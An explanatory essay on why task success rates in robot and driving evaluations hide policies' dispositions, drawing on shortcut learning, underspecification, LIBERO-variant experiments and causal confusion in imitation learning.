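# What aggregate task success hides about an embodied agent's dispositions

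## What does a success rate measure, and what is a disposition?

An embodied agent is a system that perceives and acts in a physical or simulated world, such as a robot arm, a self-driving car or a computer-controlled game character. It usually decides what to do next using a policy, a learned function that takes in observations (camera images, joint positions, sometimes a written instruction) and outputs actions. Engineers mostly judge a policy by running many rollouts, or complete attempts at a task, and calculating the success rate, the share that succeed. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) call success rate the dominant metric in robot learning and complain that papers often report it with little or no information about the number of runs, the starting conditions or what counted as success.

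Developers train policies mainly in two ways. In imitation learning, people demonstrate the task, often by steering the robot remotely, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make the demonstrated actions likely given the demonstrated observations. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a robot policy built on a model pretrained on images and text; it takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. *RL²-VLA* (2026) notes that developers typically train VLAs by imitation on large collections of demonstrations. In both kinds of training, a movement that matches the demonstration or earns the reward counts as correct, whatever cue the policy relied on.

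In imitation learning, small errors accumulate and carry the robot into situations that no demonstration covered. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls this the covariate shift problem. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) also notes that a policy can match recorded demonstrations closely and still fail once its own actions determine its next observations. Counting successes in real rollouts catches this kind of failure, which is a good part of why the success rate became the standard measure.

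### An average over conditions

Let *c* stand for one complete test condition: the objects on the table, their positions, the light, the camera, the instruction. Let *p*(π, *c*) be the probability that policy π succeeds in *c*. It need not be 0 or 1, since many policies choose their actions partly at random. The tester draws conditions with frequencies *D*(*c*). The success rate is then

*S*(π, *D*) = Σ *D*(*c*) · *p*(π, *c*),

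summed over all the conditions in the test. The published figure is an estimate of this quantity from a limited number of rollouts, often 10 to 60 on physical robots according to Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, so it carries a margin of error.

A success rate depends on how success is defined. Evaluators usually score each attempt as a success or a failure, and Snyder and colleagues point out that a policy that completes 90% of a task and a policy that never moves both score 0%. Evaluators also have to agree on what counts as a success. Three researchers on the Kress-Gazit paper watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate above the table, put the cup down and tip it over. Two called it a failure and one called it a success.

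The weights in *D* also matter. *ManipScope* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a simulated benchmark with 48 tabletop scenes in six task families, reports each policy's score twice, once with the families weighted equally and once with every rollout weighted equally. Two policies, LingBot-VA and X-WAM, swap places in the ranking depending on which average is used, even though the rollouts are the same. *D* can also change unintentionally. Kress-Gazit and colleagues' shirt-folding policy succeeded in 13 of 20 runs with the shirt in four starting positions. After the lab was reorganised, they put the shirt back in the same positions and the policy succeeded in 0 of 8 runs.

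Conditions outside the test have weight zero and drop out of the sum. Take any policy π and write a second one that does exactly the same for every observation that can arise in the test, and something arbitrary for all others. The two have identical success rates, and no number of further rollouts drawn from *D* will separate them. Suppose the agent then goes to work somewhere that mixes in a share *q* of new conditions, distributed as *N*. Its success rate there is

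(1 − *q*) · *S*(π, *D*) + *q* · *S*(π, *N*).

The test has measured *S*(π, *D*). As far as logic goes, *S*(π, *N*) can be anything from 0 to 1.

Trained networks are constrained by more than logic, since they tend to treat similar inputs similarly. A policy that can lift a cup at 10 and at 20 centimetres will very probably lift it at 15. The success rate alone does not show how far this regularity extends, so that has to be tested.

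### Two cups

A robot arm faces two cups, and an instruction names the one to lift. In every test scene, the named cup happens to be on the left. Policy A uses the instruction to find the cup and lifts it in 95% of rollouts, fumbling it in the rest. Policy B ignores the instruction and always reaches for the left cup, but it succeeds in 99% of rollouts, so anyone choosing by test score would pick B.

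If the cups are swapped in a share *q* of the scenes, and A grasps equally well on either side, A still scores 95%. B lifts the wrong cup in every swapped scene, so its score is 0.99(1 − *q*). The scores are equal when 1 − *q* = 0.95/0.99, which puts *q* at about 4%, and any larger share reverses the ranking. At *q* = 50%, A scores 95% and B scores 49.5%.

The 49.5% is as ambiguous as the 99% was, because a policy that followed every instruction but dropped half the cups would score about the same. A different kind of test resolves the ambiguity with only two runs of the same scene, where the instruction names the left cup in one run and the right cup in the other. A gets both right about 90% of the time (0.95 squared, if the two runs are independent), while B never does.

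### Dispositions and strategies

A and B differ in what they would do if the cups were swapped, even before anyone swaps them. Philosophers call this sort of property a disposition. Their standard example is fragility, since a glass is fragile even if it stays on a shelf forever. On the simplest account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) credits to Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine, a thing is disposed to do *M* in circumstances *C* if and only if it would do *M* if *C* came about. An agent's disposition can then be the whole set of such conditionals, one for each condition, with probabilities where the policy is random. A and B nearly agree on the conditionals where the named cup is on the left and differ completely on the rest.

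The simple account has trouble with interference. A fragile glass wrapped in packing material will not break when struck, yet most people would still call it fragile; the packing masks the disposition. Interference can also make an object seem to have a disposition it lacks. A styrofoam dish is not fragile, but it would break if struck within earshot of someone who hates styrofoam and tears the dish apart whenever it is struck. Both kinds of interference can occur with robots. A safety guard that halts the arm just before it closes on the wrong cup masks B's disposition, and the log shows only a harmless stop. A tester who always puts the named cup on the left makes B look like a policy that follows instructions, which is close to the styrofoam case.

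The philosophers Manley and Wasserman replace the single conditional with a proportion. On their account, a thing is disposed to do *M* in *C* if it would do *M* in a suitable proportion of the possible *C*-cases. This is very nearly a success rate, and it has the same weakness, because the proportion depends on how the cases are weighted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that such proportions are extremely hard to make sense of when so many factors affect how much each case should weigh. A robot tester avoids this problem by choosing a *D*.

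David Lewis's repair is more useful for talking about strategies. On his account, slightly simplified, a thing is disposed to do *M* in *C* if it has some intrinsic property which, if it lasted long enough, would join with *C* in causing the thing to do *M*. In a glass, that property is its molecular structure. In a policy, it is the internal strategy, the computation that turns observations into actions, such as "find the named cup and go to it" or "go left". The strategy explains the pattern in the list of conditionals, which gives us some reason to infer the untested entries from the tested ones. If an engineer could establish that nothing in the instruction affects B's movements, they could conclude that B would fail on swapped cups without having to run any swapped rollouts. But claims about internal computations can be mistaken, and if two computations produce the same behaviour in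 every condition that will ever arise, it is hard to see why anyone should care which one a robot has.

It can also be unclear what a disposition belongs to. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis imagines a disc that would cause a sensation of yellow in a person who came near it. He says that in easy cases it does not matter whether we ascribe the disposition to the disc, the person or the pair. It often does matter with robots, because a success rate measures the policy, arm, gripper and table together, and the same policy may score differently on another arm.

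B's strategy is not wrong in itself. In a factory where a machine always delivers the named cup on the left, B is the better policy by four points. Whether a strategy is wrong depends on what the designers meant the agent to do, or on what its users will need in conditions where the strategy fails. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that the choice of intended rule is "clearly in the eye of the beholder", even if people often have firm expectations.

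### Shortcuts and underspecification

"Go left" is a shortcut, which Geirhos and colleagues define as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. In one experiment, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than guessing when the shapes were elsewhere, because it had learned to classify them by location. It could also have solved the training task by using shape or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller, and nothing in the training data favoured any of these three rules over the others.

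Geirhos and colleagues sort the rules a model could learn into nested sets. Some rules fit the training data, some of those also work on fresh data from the same source, and only some of those are what the designers intended. A test on fresh data from the same source therefore cannot distinguish the intended rules from shortcuts that also work on that data. The problem is older than neural networks. Geirhos and colleagues repeat a story, from a personal communication, about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by seeing subtle differences in colour. The rats were smelling the paint, and the ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for odour.

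In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) distinguish two situations in which training settles on one rule rather than another. In the first, which they call a structural failure, a shortcut is the best predictor in the training data. For example, doctors draw ink marks around skin lesions that they suspect, so a model that diagnoses lesions scores better if it uses the ink. One would expect two models trained in the same way to share this defect. In the second, which they call underspecification, many different models do equally well on fresh data from the same source, and the training procedure returns one of them more or less by accident. The cups can illustrate either situation. The shortcut scores 99% and A scores 95%, so choosing the higher score means choosing the shortcut. If A had also reached 99%,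 something as trivial as the random seed, the number that starts off the random choices in training, could have determined whether the agent learned to read or to go left.

The simplest example D'Amour and colleagues give is an epidemic. In the standard model, infected people pass on the disease at a rate β and stay infectious for an average time *L*. Early on, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows exponentially at the rate β − 1/*L*, and the early data determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.5 per day with *L* = 5 days and β = 0.4 per day with *L* = 10 days both give a growth rate of 0.3 per day, so they fit the first weeks equally well. But the peak depends on the product β*L*, which is 2.5 in the first case and 4 in the second. In the model, about 23% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case, and about 40% in the second.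 In the pairs they plot, the peaks differ by orders of magnitude.

The same thing happens in large networks, as shown by 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 that were trained with different random seeds but were otherwise identical. On the standard test the copies scored almost the same, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's standard score barely predicted its score on the pixelated pictures. It was a better guide to performance on ObjectNet, a set of photographs that shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The spread there was only twice that on the standard test, and for a larger classifier, the standard and ObjectNet scores had a moderate correlation of 0.47.

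These models are classifiers, which make one prediction per input. A robot's actions affect what it observes next, so a small difference between two policies can grow with each step, and underspecification is probably at least as severe for robots.

### Three explanations of a failure

A policy that passes the standard test and then fails in a changed scene may have the wrong strategy because it learned a shortcut. It may instead lack a skill that the new scene demands, or the test itself may be impossible to pass or scored wrongly. Any of these can produce a failure in the swapped-cup scene. The arm may go left by habit, or it may head for the correct cup on the right but fail to grip it from that side. The test is at fault if the correct cup is out of reach or the scoring program is still checking the left one.

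Li and colleagues designed their benchmark to tell these apart. They log which object the robot moves, because a robot that lifts the wrong block cleanly does not have a gripping problem. They replay the same starting state under several instructions, each naming a different object, so that a fixed preference cannot satisfy them all. They repeat this on the original training tasks, where the scene is familiar, and separately check that the policy can carry out the movements involved. They also give the same scenes to a tool-using agent built on GPT-6, which followed every instruction on 44 of 50 starting states, making it very unlikely that the requests were impossible. They acknowledge that these checks cannot show whether a robot that takes the wrong object disregarded the instruction or misperceived the objects.

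A missing skill often shows up when the evaluator scores the stages of a task separately. One of the pancake-serving policies in the Kress-Gazit paper succeeded in 4 of 23 runs. It picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake in all 23, but lifted the pancake in only 5. That looks much more like trouble with one movement than a misunderstanding of the task. *HumanCLAW* (2026), a framework from Meta, instead isolates the model's choices. A vision-language model, which takes in images and text, chooses short commands for a simulated human body, and the framework keeps balance and motor errors out of the result.

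Faulty tests can raise a score as well as lower it. *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026) describes a simulated benchmark in which 5 of 200 scenarios register a success after about 0.3 seconds, before the policy has done anything meaningful. The same five did so for every policy whose results the evaluators kept. A policy that did nothing would have scored 2.5%. The evaluators removed the five scenarios and watched the recording of every remaining success. ManipScope has a smaller flaw of the same type. In two scenes, its success check accepts a robot that grasps a wrong object along with the right one.

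### Understanding the request and handling the object

Successes have rival explanations too, and for VLAs Chen, Manchester and Chen (2026), in *Position*, argue that current tests cannot decide between them. They divide a VLA's work into a semantic part, which works out from the image and the instruction what the task is, and a physical part, which chooses movements that suit the weight, friction and shape of the things involved. Write *z*sem for the result of the semantic part and *z*phys for the physical facts. Much of the field, they say, assumes that

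π(action | *z*sem, *z*phys) ≈ π(action | *z*sem),

that is, that a good grasp of the request is enough to choose the movement. A successful rollout is no evidence for this. The robot may have understood the words, or handled the object robustly, or met a scene very like one in its training data. Scoring by stages does not help much, in their view, since it locates a failure without explaining it.

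They find the same uncertainty at two further levels. Testers call an object new if it is missing from the robot demonstrations, but the underlying model may have been trained on thousands of web pictures of it, so nobody can tell where an apparent generalisation came from. And because benchmarks contain only instructions that the robot can carry out, robot training could remove a model's ability to recognise impossible or unsafe requests without lowering any score. Chen and colleagues also describe a "narrative drift", in which claims have grown although the tests behind them are much the same. RT-2's developers wrote in 2023 of web knowledge transferring to robot control, while later systems have been credited with reasoning and physical adaptation.

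They go too far in claiming that a model of any size trained on still images and text cannot in principle represent properties such as mass. A steel mug looks heavier than a paper cup, and text often mentions what things weigh. VLAs also train on robot demonstrations, which contain the results of actions. The narrower claim, that a success rate cannot show which part of the policy is responsible for the successes, seems right and does not depend on the claim about mass.

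Their remedy is to vary one part while holding the other fixed, either by rewording the request for the same physical scene or by keeping the request and making the object more slippery. They particularly recommend testing properties that words can express but a camera cannot see. A robot asked for "the heavier cup" can earn one score for going to the correct cup and another for lifting it properly. But if the two cups look identical and the robot has had no chance to feel their weight, no policy could choose correctly except by luck, and the failures would be due to the test's design.

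## How can a robot arm pass its tests without reading the instruction?

Researchers have varied the request and the scene separately on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark from 2023 in which a robot arm follows written instructions such as "pick up the alphabet soup". Its 40 tasks are divided into four suites: Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models* (Zhan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes these as tests of spatial reasoning, handling different objects, pursuing specified goals and completing multi-step tasks. A full test runs each task 50 times, for 2,000 rollouts in total.

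Developers usually fine-tune a policy on demonstrations of the same tasks before testing it. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the instruction, objects, surroundings and success condition typically stay the same between training and test, and only the objects' starting positions shift a little. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders, 2026) reports that the regions where objects can start are 2 to 5 centimetres wide. A LIBERO score is therefore an average over 40 tasks, each with a fixed instruction and only small changes in layout.

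Many people nevertheless read scores above 95% as general competence. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* that the tasks seem to require language and large VLAs top the ranking, so a high score came to suggest that a policy generalises broadly because of its size and its pretraining on robot data. They counted 79 papers with LIBERO results in March 2026 alone.

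### One change at a time

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, ran ten policies on LIBERO with one of seven things changed: the camera's position or angle, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background textures, the amount of image noise, or the layout, where they added objects or moved the target. These are the success rates, in per cent, for five of the ten policies:

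| Policy | Unchanged | Camera | Starting pose | Wording | Light | Background | Noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
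| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |

The three policies in the middle rows score within 1.1 points of each other on the standard test. π0 beats UniVLA by 54 points when the images are noisy but loses to it by 44 when the starting pose changes. π0-fast has the lowest standard score in the table but the highest score of all ten policies when the camera moves.

Fei and colleagues call some of these changes modest, but the camera changes are larger than that suggests. They include doubling the camera's distance from the scene and moving it around the scene by between 15 and 75 degrees. A policy trained with only one camera position may have had no chance to learn how the picture relates to the arm's movements from other positions, so these failures could reflect a missing skill as well as a shortcut. When they trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT further on over 20,000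 successful rollouts from varied scenes, its success with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but its success with a changed starting pose rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

The layout results look more like the product of a shortcut. Adding unfamiliar objects to the table made little difference to five of the policies, which suggests that they could pick out the target among distractors. Moving the target reduced their performance much more. Fei and colleagues conclude that the policies had largely memorised the target's position.

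Rewording the instruction lowered the ten policies' scores by 25 points on average, the second-smallest drop of the seven. This could mean that the policies understand many phrasings, or that the instruction has little influence on what they do.

### Blank instructions and replaced goals

Rewording an instruction is an invariance test, meaning that the correct behaviour should stay the same. A policy that ignores the instruction passes this test perfectly. To catch such a policy, a tester needs a directional test, which changes the instruction so that the correct behaviour should change in a known way.

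Fei and colleagues first gave the policy an empty instruction. They report that OpenVLA-OFT's success rate hardly changed on the Object suite and fell markedly only on the Long suite. A policy can succeed without an instruction when a scene comes with only one task, because the image is then enough to determine what to do.

The directional test kept the scene and changed the goal. The instruction and the success condition named a different object that was already on the table, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup. Success fell to nearly zero, with an especially severe drop for OpenVLA-OFT, and recordings showed that the policy still tended to carry out the original action. Random picking would have produced some successes, and poor grasping would not have sent the arm to the wrong object, so neither explains the result.

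So the policies seemed robust to rewording largely because they made so little use of the words. Fei and colleagues' figures do not quite support their stronger claim that the models tend to ignore instructions completely. OpenVLA-OFT lost 15.6 points when the wording changed, and a policy that ignored the instruction would have lost none.

Other policies depend much more on the instruction. Zhan and colleagues found that when the instruction was blank, π0's success rate fell from 94% to 25% and that of its successor, π0.5, fell from 95% to 50%. The words therefore matter, but possibly as a familiar string rather than for their meaning. Zhan and colleagues also used ChatGPT-5.2 to rewrite instructions. After simple substitutions, such as "move" for "put", π0 succeeded in 91.4% of rollouts and π0.5 in 95.0%. They then tried strange descriptions that most people could work out with some common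 sense, in which a wine bottle became a sealed container for grape-based drinks and a cabinet became "standing storage furniture". π0's success rate fell to 7.4% and π0.5's to 30.4%.

The two groups also disagree about the blank-instruction test. Fei and colleagues treat success without an instruction as a sign of a problem, while Zhan and colleagues count it as robustness. They present their method's raising of π0's score on the test from 25% to 70% as an improvement. Carrying on without an instruction is reasonable if only one task makes sense in the scene. To find out whether the policy would also carry on against an instruction, researchers have to replace the goal in the instruction with a different one.

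Zhou and colleagues found the same habits by changing the objects and the instruction. They swapped a bottle of salad dressing for a tin of alphabet soup and told a policy to put the dressing in the basket, and the arm grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle without replacing it, the gripper closed on air where the bottle usually stands. The arm also moved in almost the same way when they replaced the instruction with a string of random letters.

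The last two results are weaker evidence than they look, because there is no correct action when the bottle is missing or the request is meaningless, and the training tasks give a policy no reason to learn to stop. Moving an object is a fairer test because the robot can still carry out the instruction. When Zhou and colleagues moved the object by more than 0.2 of the simulator's units, OpenVLA and π0 failed every time. π0.5 began to fail every time at about 0.4. In the full benchmark, policies that scored above 90% on the standard tests mostly failed when objects were moved or the task changed. With moved objects on the Goal suite, π0.5 still succeeded in 38% of rollouts, while OpenVLA and π0 succeeded in none.

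Zhou and colleagues also report that a policy could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but consistently failed when one instruction asked for both in sequence.

### A policy that cannot read

Jiang and colleagues built a policy that cannot understand language and tested it on the same benchmark. Their "probe" has about 0.09 billion parameters, compared with 7 billion for OpenVLA, a VLA. It consists of an image encoder, which turns camera pictures into numbers, and a small network that turns those numbers into movements. It has no language encoder and no large-scale pretraining on robot data. It receives the task's index instead of the instruction and looks up a set of numbers it has learned for that index.

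The probe scored 99.0% on Spatial, 100% on Object, 98.8% on Goal and 92.4% on Long, compared with OpenVLA's published scores of 84.7%, 88.4%, 79.2% and 53.7%. The probe's scores are slightly inflated because Jiang and colleagues saved several versions during training and reported the one that did best on the test itself, which the benchmark's rules allow. The last saved versions average 95.1% over the four suites instead of 97.6%.

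The probe receives an index that identifies the task, so it differs from a policy that ignores the instruction. Its scores show that LIBERO does not require a policy to understand the instruction's words, and the blank-instruction results suggest that parts of LIBERO do not even require a policy to know which task was meant. The probe could not follow a new instruction, because that instruction would have no index.

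Jiang and colleagues compare LIBERO to a written driving test that someone can pass by memorising the answer key. Good drivers pass the test too, so passing is little evidence of whether someone can drive. Jiang and colleagues do not conclude that other high scorers on LIBERO lack skill.

Similar probes did worse on other benchmarks. On CALVIN, which scores a policy by the average number of tasks it completes in a chain of five instructed tasks, the probe scored between 3.1 and 3.9 depending on the training data, while the best published policies scored between 4.5 and 4.8. Jiang and colleagues conclude that CALVIN also has a shortcut, but a smaller one, because the probe matches widely used policies but not the best ones. On RoboTwin 2.0, which has two arms and much more varied scenes, the probe reached about 60% against 96%, and on the kitchen benchmark RoboCasa it reached 18.8% against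 79.2%. They take these last two gaps as a sign that neither benchmark has the shortcut. That is a reasonable first guess, but a small network may also fail because the movements are harder, in which case a larger policy could still succeed with the same shortcut.

A high score can also come from training on data that closely matches the test. SimplerEnv, a simulated copy of real robot set-ups, allows any training data, although people take success on it as evidence that a policy trained on real demonstrations also works in the simulator. Jiang and colleagues trained four tiny policies, one per task, each on 120 scripted demonstrations recorded in the simulator itself, with the objects within a few millimetres of their official test positions. Together the policies succeeded in 91 of 96 rollouts. X-VLA, a 0.9-billion-parameter VLA with broad pretraining, has a published score of 92 of 96.

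### Changes within the training range

A policy can fail in LIBERO-Plus or LIBERO-PRO simply because the new scene is out-of-distribution, meaning outside the range or combination of conditions in the training data. Jiang and colleagues therefore looked for changes that stay inside that range.

In CALVIN's training data, the blocks start anywhere within a range of positions, but the standard test always puts them in the same places. Jiang and colleagues drew new positions from the training range and changed nothing else. X-VLA's average fell from 4.17 completed tasks to 3.14, and the share of chains it finished fell from 71% to 46%. The averages of two older policies also fell, GR-1's from 3.24 to 2.50 and RoboFlamingo's from 2.37 to 1.87.

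Jiang and colleagues call this overfitting, meaning that policies come to suit one narrow test rather than the wider range of positions. They add that the drops are greater for later policies, as one would expect if the problem were getting worse over time. The drops are greater in absolute terms, but in proportion to the original scores they are nearly the same, at 25%, 23% and 21%. Similar proportional drops would also appear if the standard positions were just easier than average, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Either way, the standard score was a poor estimate of success over the range on which the policies had trained.

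When Jiang and colleagues drew new starting states for LIBERO from the same narrow range as those in the test files, the scores of three leading policies changed by less than one percentage point, so the policies had not simply memorised the original states.

A block-stacking task on SimplerEnv was changed in three ways. The instruction was reversed, from stacking green on yellow to stacking yellow on green. The blocks started on top of support blocks instead of on the table. The blocks and the arm were also given new positions. The real-robot training data contain examples of all three changes, including 41 demonstrations of green on yellow and 30 of the reverse.

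The two weaker policies did worse with the reversed instruction, with CogACT-Base falling from 20.8% to 9.7% and InternVLA-M1 from 25.3% to 16.0%. The two stronger ones, X-VLA and Dexbotic, showed no clear change, so they seem to use the instruction, at least to tell which colour goes on top. They did worse with the raised blocks, where X-VLA fell from 59.7% to 31.3% and Dexbotic from 44.8% to 27.4%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a single fixed camera makes height hard to judge, so the policies may assume that every block sits on the table, which is also a shortcut but is unrelated to language. In six of the twelve comparisons, the margin of error includes no change.

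### Good movements toward the wrong object

If a policy moves well but goes to the wrong place, scoring the grasp separately from the choice of object should show it. Emukpere and colleagues put five objects on a simulated table (an apple, an orange, a Rubik's cube, a mug and a marker) and asked for one of them. Each rollout received three scores: whether the arm ended up holding the named object, whether it grasped any object at some point, and whether the hand finished within 5 centimetres of the named one. They trained policies on progressively less predictable layouts. The smallest regions roughly match LIBERO's. These are the results for SmolVLA, a compact VLA, in per cent of 100 rollouts:

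| Where each object can start | Held the named object | Grasped any object | Ended near the named object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own region, 4 × 6 cm | 90 | 98 | 100 |
| Its own region, 8 × 12 cm | 37 | 48 | 93 |
| Its own region, 12 × 16 cm | 41 | 50 | 100 |
| Anywhere on a 35 × 50 cm table | 2 | 12 | 4 |

In the first three rows, a policy can get close to the mug by learning that "mug" means one particular part of the table. This shortcut doesn't work in the last row, where the hand hardly ever finishes near the right object. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 100,000 did not help SmolVLA. The larger π0.5 did slightly better on the fully random table, but succeeded in only 6% of rollouts.

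Emukpere and colleagues conclude that the model keeps its grasping skill but loses the link between word and object. Their table only partly supports this. Grasping of any kind also falls from 98% to 12%, so the skill is only relatively robust. They also ran SmolVLA with a single object on the random table, and it succeeded in 15% of rollouts, compared with 2% when there were several objects. Choosing the object is therefore part of the problem, but the other 85% of single-object rollouts failed for some other reason.

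A second experiment separates the two more cleanly. SmolVLA was trained on the small regions again, with each object appearing in only three of the five. The test then placed objects in the two regions where the demonstrations had never shown them, so the policy had seen every object and every region, but not those pairs. On familiar pairs, it held the named object in 44% of rollouts and always ended up near it. On new pairs, it never held the named object and finished near it in 2% of rollouts, yet it still grasped something in 31%. Since no position was harder to reach than before, this is good evidence that the policy had learned where particular objects go instead of how to find them.

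*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes BeTTER, a benchmark that applies the same idea to longer tasks as well. The researchers changed the scene or the request but kept to positions and movements that the policies had already practised. They tested π0.5, GR00T-N1.6 and Being-H0.5.

One task asks the robot to take one of two objects, which the instruction identifies either by place ("top" or "bottom") or by colour ("red" or "blue"). The test pairs each kind of instruction with a layout not used with it in training. GR00T-N1.6 took the correct object every time when the instruction gave a place, but in only 5% of rollouts when it gave a colour. A policy that ignored the colour word and always grasped something would be right about half the time over the two colours, so GR00T-N1.6 must have been using the word in the wrong way. Its movements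 showed that it responded to "red" by moving down, because the red object had been at the bottom during training. Being-H0.5 instead tended to take whatever was on top. It was right in 95% of rollouts when the instruction asked for the red object, which was on top, and in 45% when it asked for the blue one.

In another task, the policies learned to pack a burger and then fries, and to pack a burger and then a drink. The test was to pack fries and then a drink. Success rates ranged from 40% to 75% on the two familiar sequences but were 5%, 15% and 0% on the new one, where the policies tended to start with the burger. The policies also seemed to track progress by the number of burgers left. Training always began with two burgers, so when a test began with one, they skipped the burger and went straight to the fries.

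The policies did less poorly on some tests than on others. When a red block replaced a red apple, π0.5 correctly left the block alone in 85% of trials, although it did worse on a cluttered desk.

The researchers then fine-tuned π0.5 on a real arm and instructed it to put all the fruit in a basket. When the second fruit was missing, the arm packed the first and then grasped at the spot where the second should have been. When the first fruit was already in the basket, the arm either froze or went on without completing the task. Such failures therefore occur outside simulation too, but the policy had trained on only 100 demonstrations, 25 for each variation, so the result may not apply to policies trained on more.

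LIBERO would not have revealed much of this. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* also compares versions of one policy with different pretraining. On LIBERO, a version with no pretraining averaged 97.4%, and one pretrained on both robot data and image-and-text data averaged 97.2%. On CALVIN, where the test scene is new, the version without pretraining completed 3.67 tasks on average, and the pretrained one completed 4.09.

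### Models that reason before they move

All the policies described so far learned mainly by imitating demonstrations. In late 2026, some researchers began to control robots with general reasoning models instead. Such a model receives camera images, writes out its reasoning and outputs the next position for the hand. Ordinary control software then moves the arm there.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, trained an open model with 27 billion parameters, Qwen3.8-27B, in this way. They used reinforcement learning on LIBERO, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure and no demonstrations. Its success rate rose from 1.6% to 74.4%. That is well below π0.5, which had learned from demonstrations of every LIBERO task. Tang and colleagues then ran their model on four of LIBERO-PRO's changes and compared it with published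 results for π0.5:

| Condition | π0.5 (%) | Trained reasoning model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard LIBERO | 96.9 | 74.4 |
| Different task in a familiar scene | 0.75 | 57.4 |
| Objects' positions swapped | 20.8 | 57.5 |
| Instruction reworded | 95.8 | 73.3 |
| Objects restyled | 96.0 | 60.2 |

π0.5 stays ahead as long as the movement it learned is still correct. When the correct movement changes, it nearly always fails, and Tang and colleagues say that it tends to carry out the task it learned for that scene. The reasoning model loses 17 points in each of the two conditions that demand a new movement. This is the two-cup example with real policies. If new tasks made up more than about 28% of a robot's work and standard LIBERO tasks the rest, the model with the lower LIBERO score would succeed more often.

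So this model fails in this way far less, if at all. Many of its failures come from slowness and imprecise control. On the Long suite, a third of its runs ended because it filled its working memory of 256,000 tokens (word fragments). Changing the arm's starting pose lowered its score by 36.5 points. After further training on two tasks in a second simulator, it succeeded in 18 of 30 trials on a real two-armed robot it had never used. It never picked up the wrong object. In the 12 failed trials, it ran out of moves six times, left blocks out of line three times, knocked the object over twice and let a tennis ball roll away once.

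Tang and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from reasoning about the task instead of imitating demonstrations. Reasoning does affect the model's performance, since its LIBERO score falls to 21.9% when its reasoning is cut to about a quarter of the length. But the comparison with π0.5 doesn't show that reasoning caused the difference. The reasoning model is also several times larger, it learned from rewards, and it leaves the details of each movement to separate software. Any of these could help it do something new when asked.

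Tang and colleagues did not test the strongest commercial models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, on the changed versions of LIBERO. In the same set-up, the two models scored 80.6% and 76.2% respectively on standard LIBERO, both at their highest reasoning setting. The GPT-6 agent's good results on ManipScope are some indirect evidence that they would follow new instructions, although that agent had tools that the models on LIBERO lacked.

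## What have driving scores concealed?

Self-driving car researchers ran into shortcuts years before LIBERO existed. The first misleading scores came from open-loop evaluation, which compares a policy's predicted actions with those of a human driver in a recording. In closed-loop evaluation, the policy acts and has to deal with the consequences, as the robot arms did in the tests above. Closed-loop driving tests exposed some of the early shortcuts but had weaknesses of their own.

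### Copying the driver's last action

In the classic example, from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), two identical networks learn to drive by imitating a person. One receives images of the windscreen and dashboard, and the other receives the same images with the dashboard covered. A light on the dashboard comes on as soon as the driver brakes, so in the recordings "brake when the light is on" matches the driver's actions almost perfectly. On the road, the light comes on only after the network has braked, so a network that brakes only when the light is on never starts braking. The network with the covered dashboard drives better because it has to rely on something else, such as the pedestrian in front of the car.

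This mistake is called causal confusion. Braking turns the light on, and people who are braking usually keep braking for a while, so the light is correlated with the driver's next action without influencing it. In the recordings, *p*(brake | light on) is close to 1. A policy that will drive for itself needs *p*(brake | do(light on)), the probability that the driver would brake if someone switched the light on by hand, which is no higher than usual. New recordings do not reveal the mistake, because the correlation holds in them too.

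De Haan and colleagues reproduced the problem in simple control tasks and video games. For Pong, they trained two identical networks on the same demonstrations, but showed one of them the previous move as a small number in the corner of the screen. That network predicted the expert's moves in unseen recordings more accurately than the other, yet scored fewer points when it played. Across the tasks, networks that received the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those that didn't, or never caught up.

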